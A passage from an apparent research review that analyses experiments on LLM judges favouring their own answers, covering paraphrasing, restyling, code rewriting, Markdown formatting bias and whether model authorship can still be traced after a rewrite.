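Shared belief also has little to do with authorship, since a judge that thinks Mara wanted to save oil should favour that answer whoever wrote it. Testing whether a judge favours *itself* requires comparing its support for its own wrong answer with its support for another model's wrong answer, as Roytburg and colleagues argue.

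### Exchanging the reasoning

To find out whether style or agreement has more influence, Mahbub and Feng made them conflict. They kept the two options in each pair but had the judge and the competitor each write a reason for the option that the other had picked.

In the lighthouse example, the judge would now compare an argument for "to save oil" in the competitor's words with one for "to mislead the smugglers" in its own. If it still chooses "to save oil", its agreement with that answer has mattered more than the familiar style of the other. If it switches, style has mattered more, and the judge has also corrected its mistake.

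The three larger judges, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, chose the competitor's correct option more often when they had put the reason for it in their own words. The two smaller judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became less accurate, because the competitor's reasoning strengthened their support for their own wrong option. Mahbub and Feng attribute the larger judges' result to self-recognition and the smaller judges' result to shared belief. Even the larger judges kept their original option in most cases, which suggests that agreement with an answer usually mattered more than its style.

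However, judges may simply be following the better argument, which would also explain both results. In a pool of two small and three large models, each large judge has two small and two large competitors. It probably argues better than they do on average, so exchanging the authors gives the correct option a stronger case and the wrong option a weaker one. Each small judge has one small competitor and three large ones, so the exchange tends to do the reverse. Accuracy would then rise for large judges and fall for small ones even if no judge recognised anything.

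Shared belief is also an odd explanation for the smaller judges' results. These judges saw the same two options before and after the exchange, so their agreement with each should not have changed. Only the reasoning changed, and the competitor's reasoning drew them towards the wrong option. Mahbub and Feng could have separated style from the quality of the argument by showing the same exchanged pairs to judges that had written neither part, but they do not report such a test.

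### What matching the styles should have done

Agreement can explain why self-preference survives judge paraphrasing. It less easily explains why self-preference would *increase*, since the judge agreed with its own option just as much before the paraphrase. A simple model with two influences shows the problem.

Let b be how much more strongly the judge agrees with its own wrong option than with the competitor's option. Let s be the advantage an answer gains from being in the judge's wording instead of the competitor's. Both are in log-odds, where the odds are the probability that the judge picks its own option divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the two influences add up, the three experiments give the following results, in which all the numbers are invented.

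| Comparison | Judge's option worded by | Competitor's option worded by | Log-odds of choosing the judge's option | Probability if b = 1 and s = 0.4 | Probability if b = 1 and s = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Judge | Competitor | b + s | 80% | 65% |
| Judge paraphrasing | Judge | Judge | b | 73% | 73% |
| Exchanged reasoning | Competitor | Judge | b − s | 65% | 80% |

If a judge favours its own wording, s is positive, and paraphrasing should reduce harmful self-preference from 80% to 73%. Exchanging the reasoning should reduce it further, to 65%. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own wrong option less often after the exchange but more often after paraphrasing. No positive value of s produces both results, so paraphrasing must have done more than match the styles. In this example, a rise from 80% to 85% would require another effect of about 0.7 on the log-odds scale, almost twice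 the style effect that paraphrasing removed.

The smaller judges' results are easier to explain because an increase after paraphrasing doesn't require any change in the role of agreement. If these judges prefer the competitor's wording, s is negative, and both paraphrasing and the exchange should increase their harmful self-preference. Mahbub and Feng report increases in both experiments.

In the model, the judge gives agreement the same weight in every comparison. Mahbub and Feng's phrase "takes over" suggests that this weight might change. Suppose a judge decides half of its verdicts by style and half by agreement. If style favours its own answer 70% of the time and agreement favours it 90% of the time, the judge chooses its own answer in 80% of cases. With the styles matched, it might decide every verdict by agreement and choose its own answer in 90%. Shared belief would then explain the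 increase, but only if agreement favours the judge's answer more strongly than style does and the judge relies more on agreement when the styles match. Mahbub and Feng did not test either condition.

### Other reasons the bias could have grown

Paraphrasing may remove wording that made the competitor's answer convincing, for example when Llama-3.1-8B rewords an answer by DeepSeek-V3. Mahbub and Feng found that weaker models often prefer other models' reasoning even when their own answer is correct. The loss of the original wording would explain an increase among the small judges, but not the increase for DeepSeek-V3, which chose the correct option more often when the reason for it was in its own words.

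A judge may also weaken an argument it disagrees with. In every harmful case, the judge rewords a defence of an option it had rejected when it answered the question. It might change "this shows" to "this may suggest", or give a decisive remark less emphasis. The experiment with exchanged reasoning offers slight evidence against this, because the large judges wrote reasons for options they had rejected and then chose those options more often. But a model may argue more strongly for an option when it has to build the case itself than when it only rewords someone else's.

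Paraphrasing could lose details even if the judge has no opinion about the answer. In the lighthouse example, the competitor's correct answer is convincing because of the missing flag and Mara's remark, both of which a judge can check by rereading the passage. Without them, that answer is an unsupported claim about smugglers, while the judge's own answer still includes the two barrels of oil as evidence. Any reader might then find the wrong answer better supported.

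Rewording can also help an answer. A large model might make a small model's clumsy explanation clearer, and a judge that favours text with low perplexity should rate the competitor's answer higher once it is in the judge's own words. If lost detail explains DeepSeek-V3's result, the loss must have outweighed any such gains.

Some evidence from a different procedure suggests that matching styles does not in itself increase self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), an outside model rewrote both answers in the same style, and self-preference fell but did not disappear. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the measure of bias were different. Still, it gives some reason to suspect that the increase under judge paraphrasing comes from the judge doing the rewriting, from only the competitor's answer being rewritten, or from both.

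### The missing controls

Mahbub and Feng checked the synonym edits using judges that had written neither answer, OpenAI's o3, and human raters. They report none of these checks for the paraphrases, although paraphrasing changes far more of an answer than replacing two words with synonyms. They also leave judge paraphrasing out of their comparison of synonym replacement with other methods.

A simple test would be to have a third model compare the judge's wrong answer with the competitor's correct one, before and after the paraphrase. If the judge's support for the wrong answer rose by 6 points and the third model's rose by 5, most of the increase would come from damage to the correct answer. If the third model's support did not change, damage would be an unlikely explanation, and the cause would have to be specific to the judge. The judge could also paraphrase both answers, so that both had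 the same chance of losing detail.

As with the synonym edit, the rule for inconsistent verdicts could affect the result, this time by exaggerating a loss in accuracy. Suppose a judge is right in 30 of 100 harmful cases, and paraphrasing makes it inconsistent in ten of those 30. Excluding those ten lowers its accuracy to 22% (20 out of 90), although it has not chosen its own answer in any additional case. Ruling this out would require knowing how often each judge was inconsistent after paraphrasing.

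Mahbub and Feng also do not report how paraphrasing affects the legitimate cases. If it makes a judge choose its own answer more often there too, it corrects some mistakes. If a judge as accurate as DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer 5 points more often in every kind of case, it would lose 17 correct verdicts and gain 33 in every 1,000 pairs, the reverse of the earlier illustration. The judge would be more accurate overall, although its harmful self-preference would be worse.

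### Whether self-preference can be eliminated

Mahbub and Feng conclude that their result reveals "the impossibility of a complete elimination of self-preference". They argue that eliminating it would require a judge to decide independently of its beliefs about what is correct. Elsewhere they write more cautiously that complete elimination is "not plausible".

An edit that preserves meaning can change how the judge's answer argues that Mara wanted to save oil, but it cannot turn the answer into one about smugglers. If the judge favours the answer partly because of the option it defends, such an edit cannot remove that part of the preference. This follows without any experiment, so it does not depend on how good the paraphrases were.

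Whether the claim holds for self-preference in general depends on the definition. Mahbub and Feng count every choice of the judge's own answer as self-preference, including the correct ones, so a judge could eliminate it only by rejecting its own good answers. To eliminate just the harmful part, a judge would have to recognise its mistake every time it sees a better answer, which is more than anyone can expect. If self-preference instead means extra support for an answer because the judge wrote it, a judge can be free of it and still have beliefs. For example, a judge that picks "to save oil" 80% of the time, whether it or another model wrote that answer, is relying on its beliefs and making many mistakes, but it is not favouring itself.

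A judge's beliefs can also change between answering and judging. When judging, it sees a competitor's argument for one of the four options, which it did not see when answering. Mahbub and Feng note that a model receives different prompts in the two roles and does not behave in exactly the same way. GLM-4.5-Air rejected its own wrong answer in 61% of the harmful cases before any edit, so a model does not always defend the option it picked. On some tasks the judge can also use evidence that doesn't depend on its beliefs, for instance by running two programs to see which one works.

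The more modest aim that Mahbub and Feng propose is to keep a judge from relying too much on its prior belief. They do not define how much is too much, but probability theory offers one way to do so. Before reading the two arguments, a judge should trust its own answer as much as its record justifies. For DeepSeek-V3, a true win rate of 66% corresponds to odds of about 1.9 to 1. The judge should then adjust these odds according to the arguments:

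odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

Suppose the arguments favour the competitor's answer by a factor of 2.5. The judge's odds that its own answer is right fall from 1.9 to about 0.8, so it should choose the competitor's. Now suppose the judge assumed it was right in 73% of the pairs, the win rate that DeepSeek-V3 gave itself. It would start from odds of 2.7, and the same arguments would lower them only to about 1.1, so it would keep its own wrong answer. Both judges use their prior beliefs, but the second gives too much weight to its belief that it is right.

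Telling a judge to ignore its beliefs may not be enough to correct this. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* explicitly told models to ignore whether a claim was true, but their scores still depended on whether the claim matched their beliefs.

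## Restyling answers and code with an outside model

When the judge reworded its competitor's answer, harmful self-preference rose. Measured self-preference fell in two other experiments, where an outside model that neither wrote nor judged the answers did the rewriting. In one, the outside model rewrote both answers to everyday requests. In the other, it rewrote only the judge's answer, a short computer program.

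### Both answers in the same style

*Beyond the Surface* asked models to answer 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions to chatbots, in at most 200 words each. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers to each request in an "attractive" or "humorous" style.

They report scores for two pairs of models. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B were pre-trained only, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had also been trained to act as assistants. Each model judged its own answers against those of the other model in its pair. The researchers showed the judge the answers in both orders, averaged its probabilities, and counted the answer with the higher average as the winner.

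Requests like these have no answer key, so nobody can sort the comparisons into harmful and legitimate cases as Mahbub and Feng did with QuALITY. The researchers instead compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of reference judges.

### The DBG score

The name stands for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge, meaning the panel. The derivation starts by giving each answer a true quality. Let δ be the quality of the judge's answer minus the quality of the competitor's, and let b be the extra credit the judge gives an answer for being its own. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into win probabilities, then gives

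probability that the judge picks its own answer = σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference between the two over all requests:

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

In practice, the first term is the win rate the judge gives its own answers, and the second is the win rate the panel gives them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave them 50.0%. The panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points. If the panel was right, Qwen underrated its own answers, even though the gap between Qwen's and Llama's ratings looks like mild self-preference by one of them.

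The panel normally consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. To check it, the researchers asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers from the two Llama-3.1 assistants. People gave the larger model a win rate of 63% and the panel gave it 66%, but the panel agreed with people on only 74 pairs. The panel is therefore better at estimating a win rate than at judging a single pair, and even its win rates can be a few points off.

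### Lower scores after restyling

All four scores fell when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers.

| Judge | Style of the rewritten answers | DBG before, in points | DBG after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Only the first change is large. With 500 requests, a drop of 11.5 points is about 58 comparisons, while the drop for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is four comparisons.

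The scores of the larger models are also within the error of the panel. Because DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting, the researchers removed it from the panel for this experiment so that it wouldn't grade its own text. That was sensible, but it left only two reference judges, which have no majority when they disagree. The change of panel moved the scores of the Llama pair even before any rewriting. Llama-3.1-70B went from 0.4 with three reference judges to 3.3 with two, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 21.6 to 18.7. This shift of 2.9 points is larger than the effect of restyling on Llama-3.1-70B.

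Adding the two scores in a pair cancels out the panel's effect, because any change in the panel's verdicts that lowers one model's win rate raises the other's by the same amount. The sum is how much more often one model picks its own answers than the other model picks those same answers. For the Llama pair, it was 22.0 points with either panel and fell to 8.6 after restyling. For the Qwen pair, it fell from 10.4 to 7.1. Restyling therefore brought the two judges' verdicts closer together, regardless of the panel's quality, but it is less certain that this happened because either judge became less biased.

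### A moving score with a fixed bias

The DBG score depends on both the bias and the quality gap between the answers. Suppose a judge always gives its own answers extra credit of b = 0.4.

| Quality gap δ | Unbiased judge picks the answer | Judge with b = 0.4 picks it | DBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal answers) | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 points |
| 2 (the judge's answer is much better) | 88.1% | 91.7% | 3.6 points |

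A small bias changes many verdicts when two answers are equally good, but few when one is clearly better, because the judge would usually have picked the better answer anyway. A rewrite that widened the gap between the answers from 0 to 2 would therefore cut the score by almost two thirds, even if the bias stayed the same. The score of Llama-3.1-8B fell by a similar proportion.

*Beyond the Surface* shows this dependence with an approximation. When the bias is small and only weakly related to the quality gap, the score is roughly the average bias multiplied by the average slope of σ, which is steepest where the answers are equal in quality. Comparing scores before and after a rewrite is therefore fair only if the rewrite leaves the quality gaps unchanged.

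Counting winners makes the problem worse, because a bias of 0.4 then changes a verdict only if the judge's answer is worse than the competitor's by less than 0.4. This is true of 20% of comparisons if the quality gaps are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 5% if they are spread evenly between −4 and 4. The researchers defend counting winners as a close approximation when a judge's probabilities are near 0 or 1, but a modest bias matters least in those comparisons.

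An outside model seems more likely to narrow the gaps than to widen them, since the same capable writer polishes both answers. Narrower gaps raise the score in the formula, which would not explain the drop, but they could explain it if the smaller judge was mostly guessing. A judge that picks at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. If the panel gives it 30%, its DBG score is 20 points, even though it does not favor itself. The following win rates are invented, but they reproduce all four scores of the Llama pair exactly.

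| | Before restyling | After restyling |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's win rate for Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3% | 42.8% |
| Win rate that Llama-3.1-8B gives itself by guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| **DBG of Llama-3.1-8B** | **18.7** | **7.2** |
| Panel's win rate for Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7% | 57.2% |
| Win rate that Llama-3.1-70B gives itself | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| **DBG of Llama-3.1-70B** | **3.3** | **1.4** |

In this scenario, DeepSeek-V3 improves the small model's answers more than the large model's, and the panel's verdicts reflect this. The small judge's score falls by 11.5 points even though it is still choosing at random, as it was before.

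Weak judges could plausibly be guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by far the smallest model in a comparison of Qwen sizes, had a DBG score of 41.7 against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the 14B version scored 2.1. A judge choosing at random would also score 41.7 if the panel gave the smallest model 8.3% of the wins. The researchers suggest that larger models score lower because they are better at judging, which is consistent with small models guessing. To tell guessing from self-preference, one could have Llama-3.1-8B judge two other models whose answers differ in quality by about as much as those of the Llama pair. If it still picked the weaker answer half the time, its high score would have little to do with having written one of the answers.

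### Weak evidence on meaning and none on recognition

The researchers also checked whether the rewriting had kept the answers' meaning. They used answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is not one of the four judges in the restyling results. A separate model turned each original and each rewrite into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text. The researchers then plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. The originals and the rewrites covered much the same area, and the researchers concluded that the rewriting had mainly changed the style.

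Such a plot could hide serious damage. An answer about cleaning a showerhead will stay closer to other texts about showerheads than to a text about tax, even if the rewriter leaves out a step or doubles the vinegar. Two overlapping clouds also don't show that each rewrite is close to its own original. Even if the meaning matched perfectly, the quality could still change, because an "attractive" rewrite is meant to make an answer more appealing and may succeed more with some answers than others.

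The experiment did not test self-recognition, so the lower scores don't show that restyling worked by hiding authorship. The researchers conclude only that style contributes to self-preference and that the content of the answers may account for the rest.

### Rewriting only the judge's program

Mahbub and Feng did test recognition when they restyled code. Code also allows a much better check on meaning than prose does, because anyone can run both versions and compare their outputs.

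They used Python solutions to problems from MBPP+, the set of short programming tasks Chen and colleagues had used. The judges were Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the six competitors ranged from small models such as Llama-3.2 (1B) to GPT-4o. They kept only harmful cases and had Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrite the judge's wrong program. They prompted it to change the structure or idiom of the code, keep the logic, and leave the comments alone.

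Suppose a task asks for the largest product of any two numbers in a list, and the judge's program loops through the list to find the two largest numbers and multiplies them. Given −5, −4, 2 and 3, it returns 6, although the right answer is 20. A restyled version might sort the list and multiply the last two numbers, which looks quite different but still returns 6. If Qwen3-Coder had corrected the mistake while restyling, the program would return 20, and comparing the outputs would reveal the correction. Mahbub and Feng discarded every rewrite whose output differed from the original's on any of the problem's test cases, which removed 2% of the data.

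Like the two-word edit, this restyling changed only the judge's own answer. The competitor's program kept its original style, so the two programs, unlike the AlpacaEval answers, did not end up looking alike.

### Results against each competitor

The table gives the results in the harmful cases. The case counts are inferred from the percentages and are the smallest that fit. For instance, a recognition score of 68.18% requires at least 22 cases, of which the judge got 15 right.

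| Judge and competitor | Cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recognition before | Recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-70B** against | | | | | |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 22 | 18.18% | 18.18% | 68.18% | 68.18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 25.71% | 35.29% | 42.86% | 32.35% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 37.21% | 37.21% | 25.58% | 17.07% |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 15 | 33.33% | 42.86% | 46.67% | 42.86% |
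| Mistral 7B | 9 | 22.22% | 22.22% | 33.33% | 55.56% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 28 | 14.29% | 22.22% | 39.29% | 25.93% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** against | | | | | |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 14 | 14.29% | 35.71% | 35.71% | 30.77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 22.73% | 54.55% | 13.64% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 39.02% | 50.00% | 6.90% | 3.57% |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 6 | 66.67% | 83.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 37.50% | 50.00% | 12.50% | 12.50% |
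| Phi-3.5 Mini | 15 | 13.33% | 13.33% | 33.33% | 20.00% |

Accuracy rose in eight pairings of judge and competitor and fell in none. The gain of almost 17 points against Llama-3.2 probably comes from a single verdict. If the smallest counts are the true ones, Llama-3.1-70B went from 40 correct verdicts out of 152 to 46 out of 149, a gain that could be chance. Llama-3.3-70B went from 32 out of 106 to about 48 out of 105, which is less likely to be chance, but the cases are not independent because the same wrong program can appear against several competitors.

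If restyling helps by hiding authorship, accuracy should rise where recognition falls. Both happened in only five of the twelve rows. The largest accuracy gain in the table, from 22.73% to 54.55% by Llama-3.3-70B against GPT-3.5 Turbo, came with no loss of recognition. Recognition went from 13.64% to 14.29%, probably three correct replies both times, out of 22 and then 21. Against GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B recognised its own programs less often after the rewrite but was no better at rejecting them.

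The recognition scores are strange in another way. All but one started below 50%, so the judges usually named the competitor's program as their own. Most of these scores fell further after restyling, but if the judges had lost all trace of authorship, they would have had to guess, and their scores would have risen towards 50%.

One explanation is that the judges claimed as their own whichever program looked better, which in a harmful case is often the competitor's. If so, anything that makes a judge's own program less appealing will lead it to pick the competitor's more often in both tests, which raises measured accuracy in one and lowers measured recognition in the other. Mahbub and Feng take this pattern as support for the hypothesis, but it would then appear even if the rewriting had only made the code look worse.

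For code, Mahbub and Feng report no third-party control like the one they ran for the two-word edit. They also restyled only wrong programs, so the results don't show whether restyling would make the judges reject their own correct programs.

### Code style and verdicts on human programs

Changes in style can alter a judge's opinion of a program even when the judge cannot have written it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed all comments from programs that people had submitted to a programming contest and asked six models whether each program was correct. The researchers then edited the programs without changing what they did.

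Replacing the variable names with random 24-letter strings made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more lenient, reducing the share of wrong C++ programs it rejected from 79.3% to 66.7%. Adding an unused function made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient towards wrong Python programs and GPT-4o slightly stricter, so the direction of the effect depends on the judge as well as the edit.

Comments had the largest effect on GPT-4o. When Moon and colleagues inserted comments that described the wrong task, GPT-4o rejected more Python programs, both correct and incorrect. The share of incorrect programs it rejected rose from 63.1% to 82.5%, and the share of correct programs it accepted fell from 84.7% to 60.5%.

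This may matter for the MBPP+ experiment, because Qwen3-Coder had to rewrite the code without changing the comments. In the example above, a comment such as "loop through the list and keep the two largest" might end up next to a line that sorts the list. This mismatch is much milder than a comment about a different task, but it could lead a judge to judge its own program less favorably, which counts as an improvement in harmful cases. The comments also contain some of the judge's own prose, so the rewrite did not remove every cue to authorship.

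### A liking for formatted text

Judges also have preferences about the layout of ordinary answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured these with 50 pairs of texts that had the same content. One text in each pair used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other was plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both, so authorship cannot explain a judge's preference. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The style bias is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose Markdown.

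To see whether Markdown was simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer also chose between the texts in 30 of the pairs, without knowing which layout would come first.

| Judge | Style bias, all pairs | Chose Markdown in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
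| Two people | not measured | 57% |

Four of the five models favored Markdown considerably more than the two people did. Two people is a small sample, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, close to chance. Other readers may care more about layout, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models. The models' preference also varied with the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for mathematics and had no preference for creative writing, while GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing.

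The exact values depend on the test material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that a judge's measured preference for a Markdown bullet changes with the length of the accompanying text. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so the results describe models of that time.

A judge's general preference for Markdown can look exactly like self-preference. Suppose a judge writes in Markdown, its competitor writes in prose, and their answers are equally good. With a style bias of 0.40 and no ties, the judge picks its own answer 70% of the time. A panel with no layout preference picks that answer 50% of the time, so the judge gets a DBG score of 20 points. If an outside model then rewrites both answers as prose, the judge picks its own 50% of the time and the score drops to zero.

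The rewriting has removed a real bias, but that bias did not depend on the judge recognising its own text. The judge would have given the same 70% to a third model that wrote in Markdown. The DBG score cancels a style preference only to the extent that the panel shares it. If the panel had favoured Markdown as much as the judge did, the score in this example would have been zero even before the rewriting.

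Neither restyling experiment separates this kind of bias from a bias towards the judge's own work. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for tone, persuasiveness or length. Length is a plausible influence, because a rewriter can give two answers the same tone and still leave one longer. When Soumik padded answers without adding facts, Llama 3.3-70B preferred the longer version, with a bias of +0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one.

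### Separating style from self-preference

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, designed a measure that addresses both the quality gap and the general liking for a style. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers keep only pairs whose average scores differ by at most 0.25 and count how often a judge picks its own answer. They then subtract a baseline, computed without the judge's own answers, to remove preferences the judge would also show between other models.

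In one of their pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommend soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar, and the two answers' scores differ by 0.125. A judge that strongly prefers one of these answers is very unlikely to be responding to quality. Because the gap is near zero in every pair, a fixed bias should also produce a fairly stable score, unlike in the DBG calculation above.

The answers in a pair are only approximately equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they graded the same answer, more than twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allow within a pair. Even so, running this measure before and after restyling would be a better test than the DBG score of whether restyling reduces a judge's preference for its own answers. If only the baseline changed, the restyling would have affected a general preference for certain styles.

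Restyling also doesn't correct errors that come from the content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes 72 mathematics solutions by students that a judge mismarked by at least two points. After the researchers rewrote the solutions in a standard format with the same logic, 64 marks were still off by at least two points, and only two were exactly right. Self-preference played no part, since the solutions were by students. But a judge that cannot follow an unfamiliar argument will probably also struggle with a competitor's correct answer, however it is worded.

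### Choosing the rewriting model

Neither the judge nor the competitor should do the rewriting, given what happened when judges paraphrased their competitors. A model from the same family as either one may also be a poor choice. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that work with images as well as text. Among models built on Qwen, nine of the twelve pairings of one model with another showed a positive bias towards the other model. If a Qwen model rewrote only one of two answers, a Qwen judge might therefore favour that answer. Both restyling experiments avoided this by using a rewriter from a different family than the judges.

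If a panel of reference judges measures the result, it should not include the model that did the rewriting. Replacing that model with another judge would be better than using a smaller panel, as the 2.9-point shift in the Llama pair shows. The same judges should also score the text before and after the rewriting.

As with the two-word edit, changing both answers is fairer than changing one. But a strong rewriter can improve a weak answer more than a good one, which may remove the difference in quality that the judge is supposed to detect.

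A very capable model is therefore not automatically the best rewriter. A rewriter has to understand an answer well enough to preserve the details, but it must also leave mistakes in place. Tests can catch an unwanted repair in code, but with prose someone has to compare the claims in the two versions, and an embedding plot can't replace that comparison. A request for plain, neutral wording is also less likely to make the rewriter add or embellish than a request for an attractive or humorous answer.

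A language model may not be necessary for changing formatting alone. A short program can strip the Markdown symbols from both answers, which removes much of the visible difference in layout without changing any words. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before models judge each other's answers, or telling the judge to ignore it. Asking the judge to reason step by step also reduced style bias, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

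Before relying on a rewriter, a developer could test it on answers of known quality, including legitimate cases, and repeat the test with judges that wrote neither answer.

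## Traces of authorship that survive rewriting

Synonym replacement, judge paraphrasing and outside restyling change an answer's wording but aim to keep its content. These edits cannot hide authorship completely if a model's habits also show in the content, such as which points it makes and in what order. Researchers have measured how much evidence of authorship remains after a rewrite by training programs to identify which model wrote a text.

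### Naming the source model after a rewrite

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers and tested it on the rest. From the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer, the classifier identified which of the five models wrote it 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

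GPT-4o mini then rewrote the answers by paraphrasing them, translating them into Chinese, or summarising them in one paragraph. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of rewrite. They did the same for four small models trained to follow instructions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and for their base versions, which lack that training.

| Text | Five chat models | Four instruction-trained models | Four base models |
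|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

After paraphrasing, the classifier still identified the right chat model about nine times out of ten, though its error rate rose from about 2% to 9%. (Its accuracy on the original chat answers was 97.8% in this comparison, slightly higher than in the main result.)

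Each classifier was trained on rewritten text, so it could learn whatever clues the rewriting had left. The scores therefore measure how much information about the author remains. They don't show whether a classifier trained only on original answers would still recognise the paraphrases. An LM judge is closer to that kind of classifier because nobody trains it on rewritten versions of its own answers, so its recognition could fall much further.

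Later work suggests that attribution is less accurate when the text differs from the training examples. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns each model family's writing style and attributes a text to the family most likely to have produced it. When both the subject area and the model version were new to the system, its accuracy was 74.27%, still nine points better than the best alternative. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of shortened, reformatted and paraphrased text in English, Chinese and Persian, cites recent findings that attribution does not always transfer reliably between languages. The 91.8% for Chinese translations probably depends on having Chinese translations to train on.

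A rewriter can also deliberately imitate a particular model. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) trained a small model to do this, and classifiers attributed its rewrites to the chosen model in 47% to 70% of cases, depending on the subject area. Judge paraphrasing has a similar aim but does not involve this training.

### What stays the same in a paraphrase

Much of the evidence of authorship in an unedited answer is in its vocabulary. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, accuracy on the chat models was still 88.9%, but it fell to 39.1% when they shuffled the letters. ChatGPT often begins with "certainly", and Claude often refers back to the prompt with "according to the text". A paraphrase can replace such phrases, so the classifiers trained on paraphrases probably relied more on other features.

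One published example shows what these traces might be. Asked how to cope with loneliness, ChatGPT gave eleven numbered tips, each with a bold title and a sentence or two of explanation. Claude grouped its advice under seven headings, with short bullet points and almost no explanation. GPT-4o mini paraphrased ChatGPT's answer, changing "Pet Companionship" to "Get a Pet", but kept all eleven tips in the same order, with the numbers, bold titles and explanations. Even its one-paragraph summary mentioned all eleven in that order.

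When Sun and colleagues replaced all the text with "xxx" and left only the formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, a classifier still identified the chat model 73.1% of the time. They interpret the results for paraphrases as evidence that models differ in meaning as well as in wording, but if most paraphrases kept their layout, as this one did, part of the 91.4% accuracy on paraphrases comes from formatting. Formatting can't be the only remaining clue, though, because accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when they prompted the instruction-trained models to answer in plain text.

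The answers in Mahbub and Feng's reading test were much shorter. A model that gives one reason for one option has little room to show a characteristic order or level of detail. The main trace that survives is the chosen option, because an edit has to preserve it.

### Why a judge may not use these traces

A classifier's success shows that the traces exist, but a judge has had no comparable training in using them and gets no labelled samples. With only ten training samples, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the instruction-trained models 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifiers also did better with more text, up to about 256 tokens, whereas the reason in the example answer from the reading test was only 22 words long.

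Mistral-Small's recognition score of 8% also points to this gap. Its answers may well have contained enough information to identify their author, but the judge did not use it to answer correctly.

A trace can also affect a verdict without the judge recognizing the author, as Markdown does when a judge favors it in general. To find out which traces matter, researchers could change one at a time, for example by reordering the tips, and record both the judge's verdict and its guess about the author.

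Models also share many of their habits. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. When they trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the accuracy of distinguishing the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A competitor's answer may therefore be almost as familiar to a judge as its own.

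### Familiarity instead of recognition

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference comes from familiarity, measured by perplexity. This explanation overlaps with self-recognition because familiarity can be a clue to authorship, but the two differ when a judge reads familiar text by another author.

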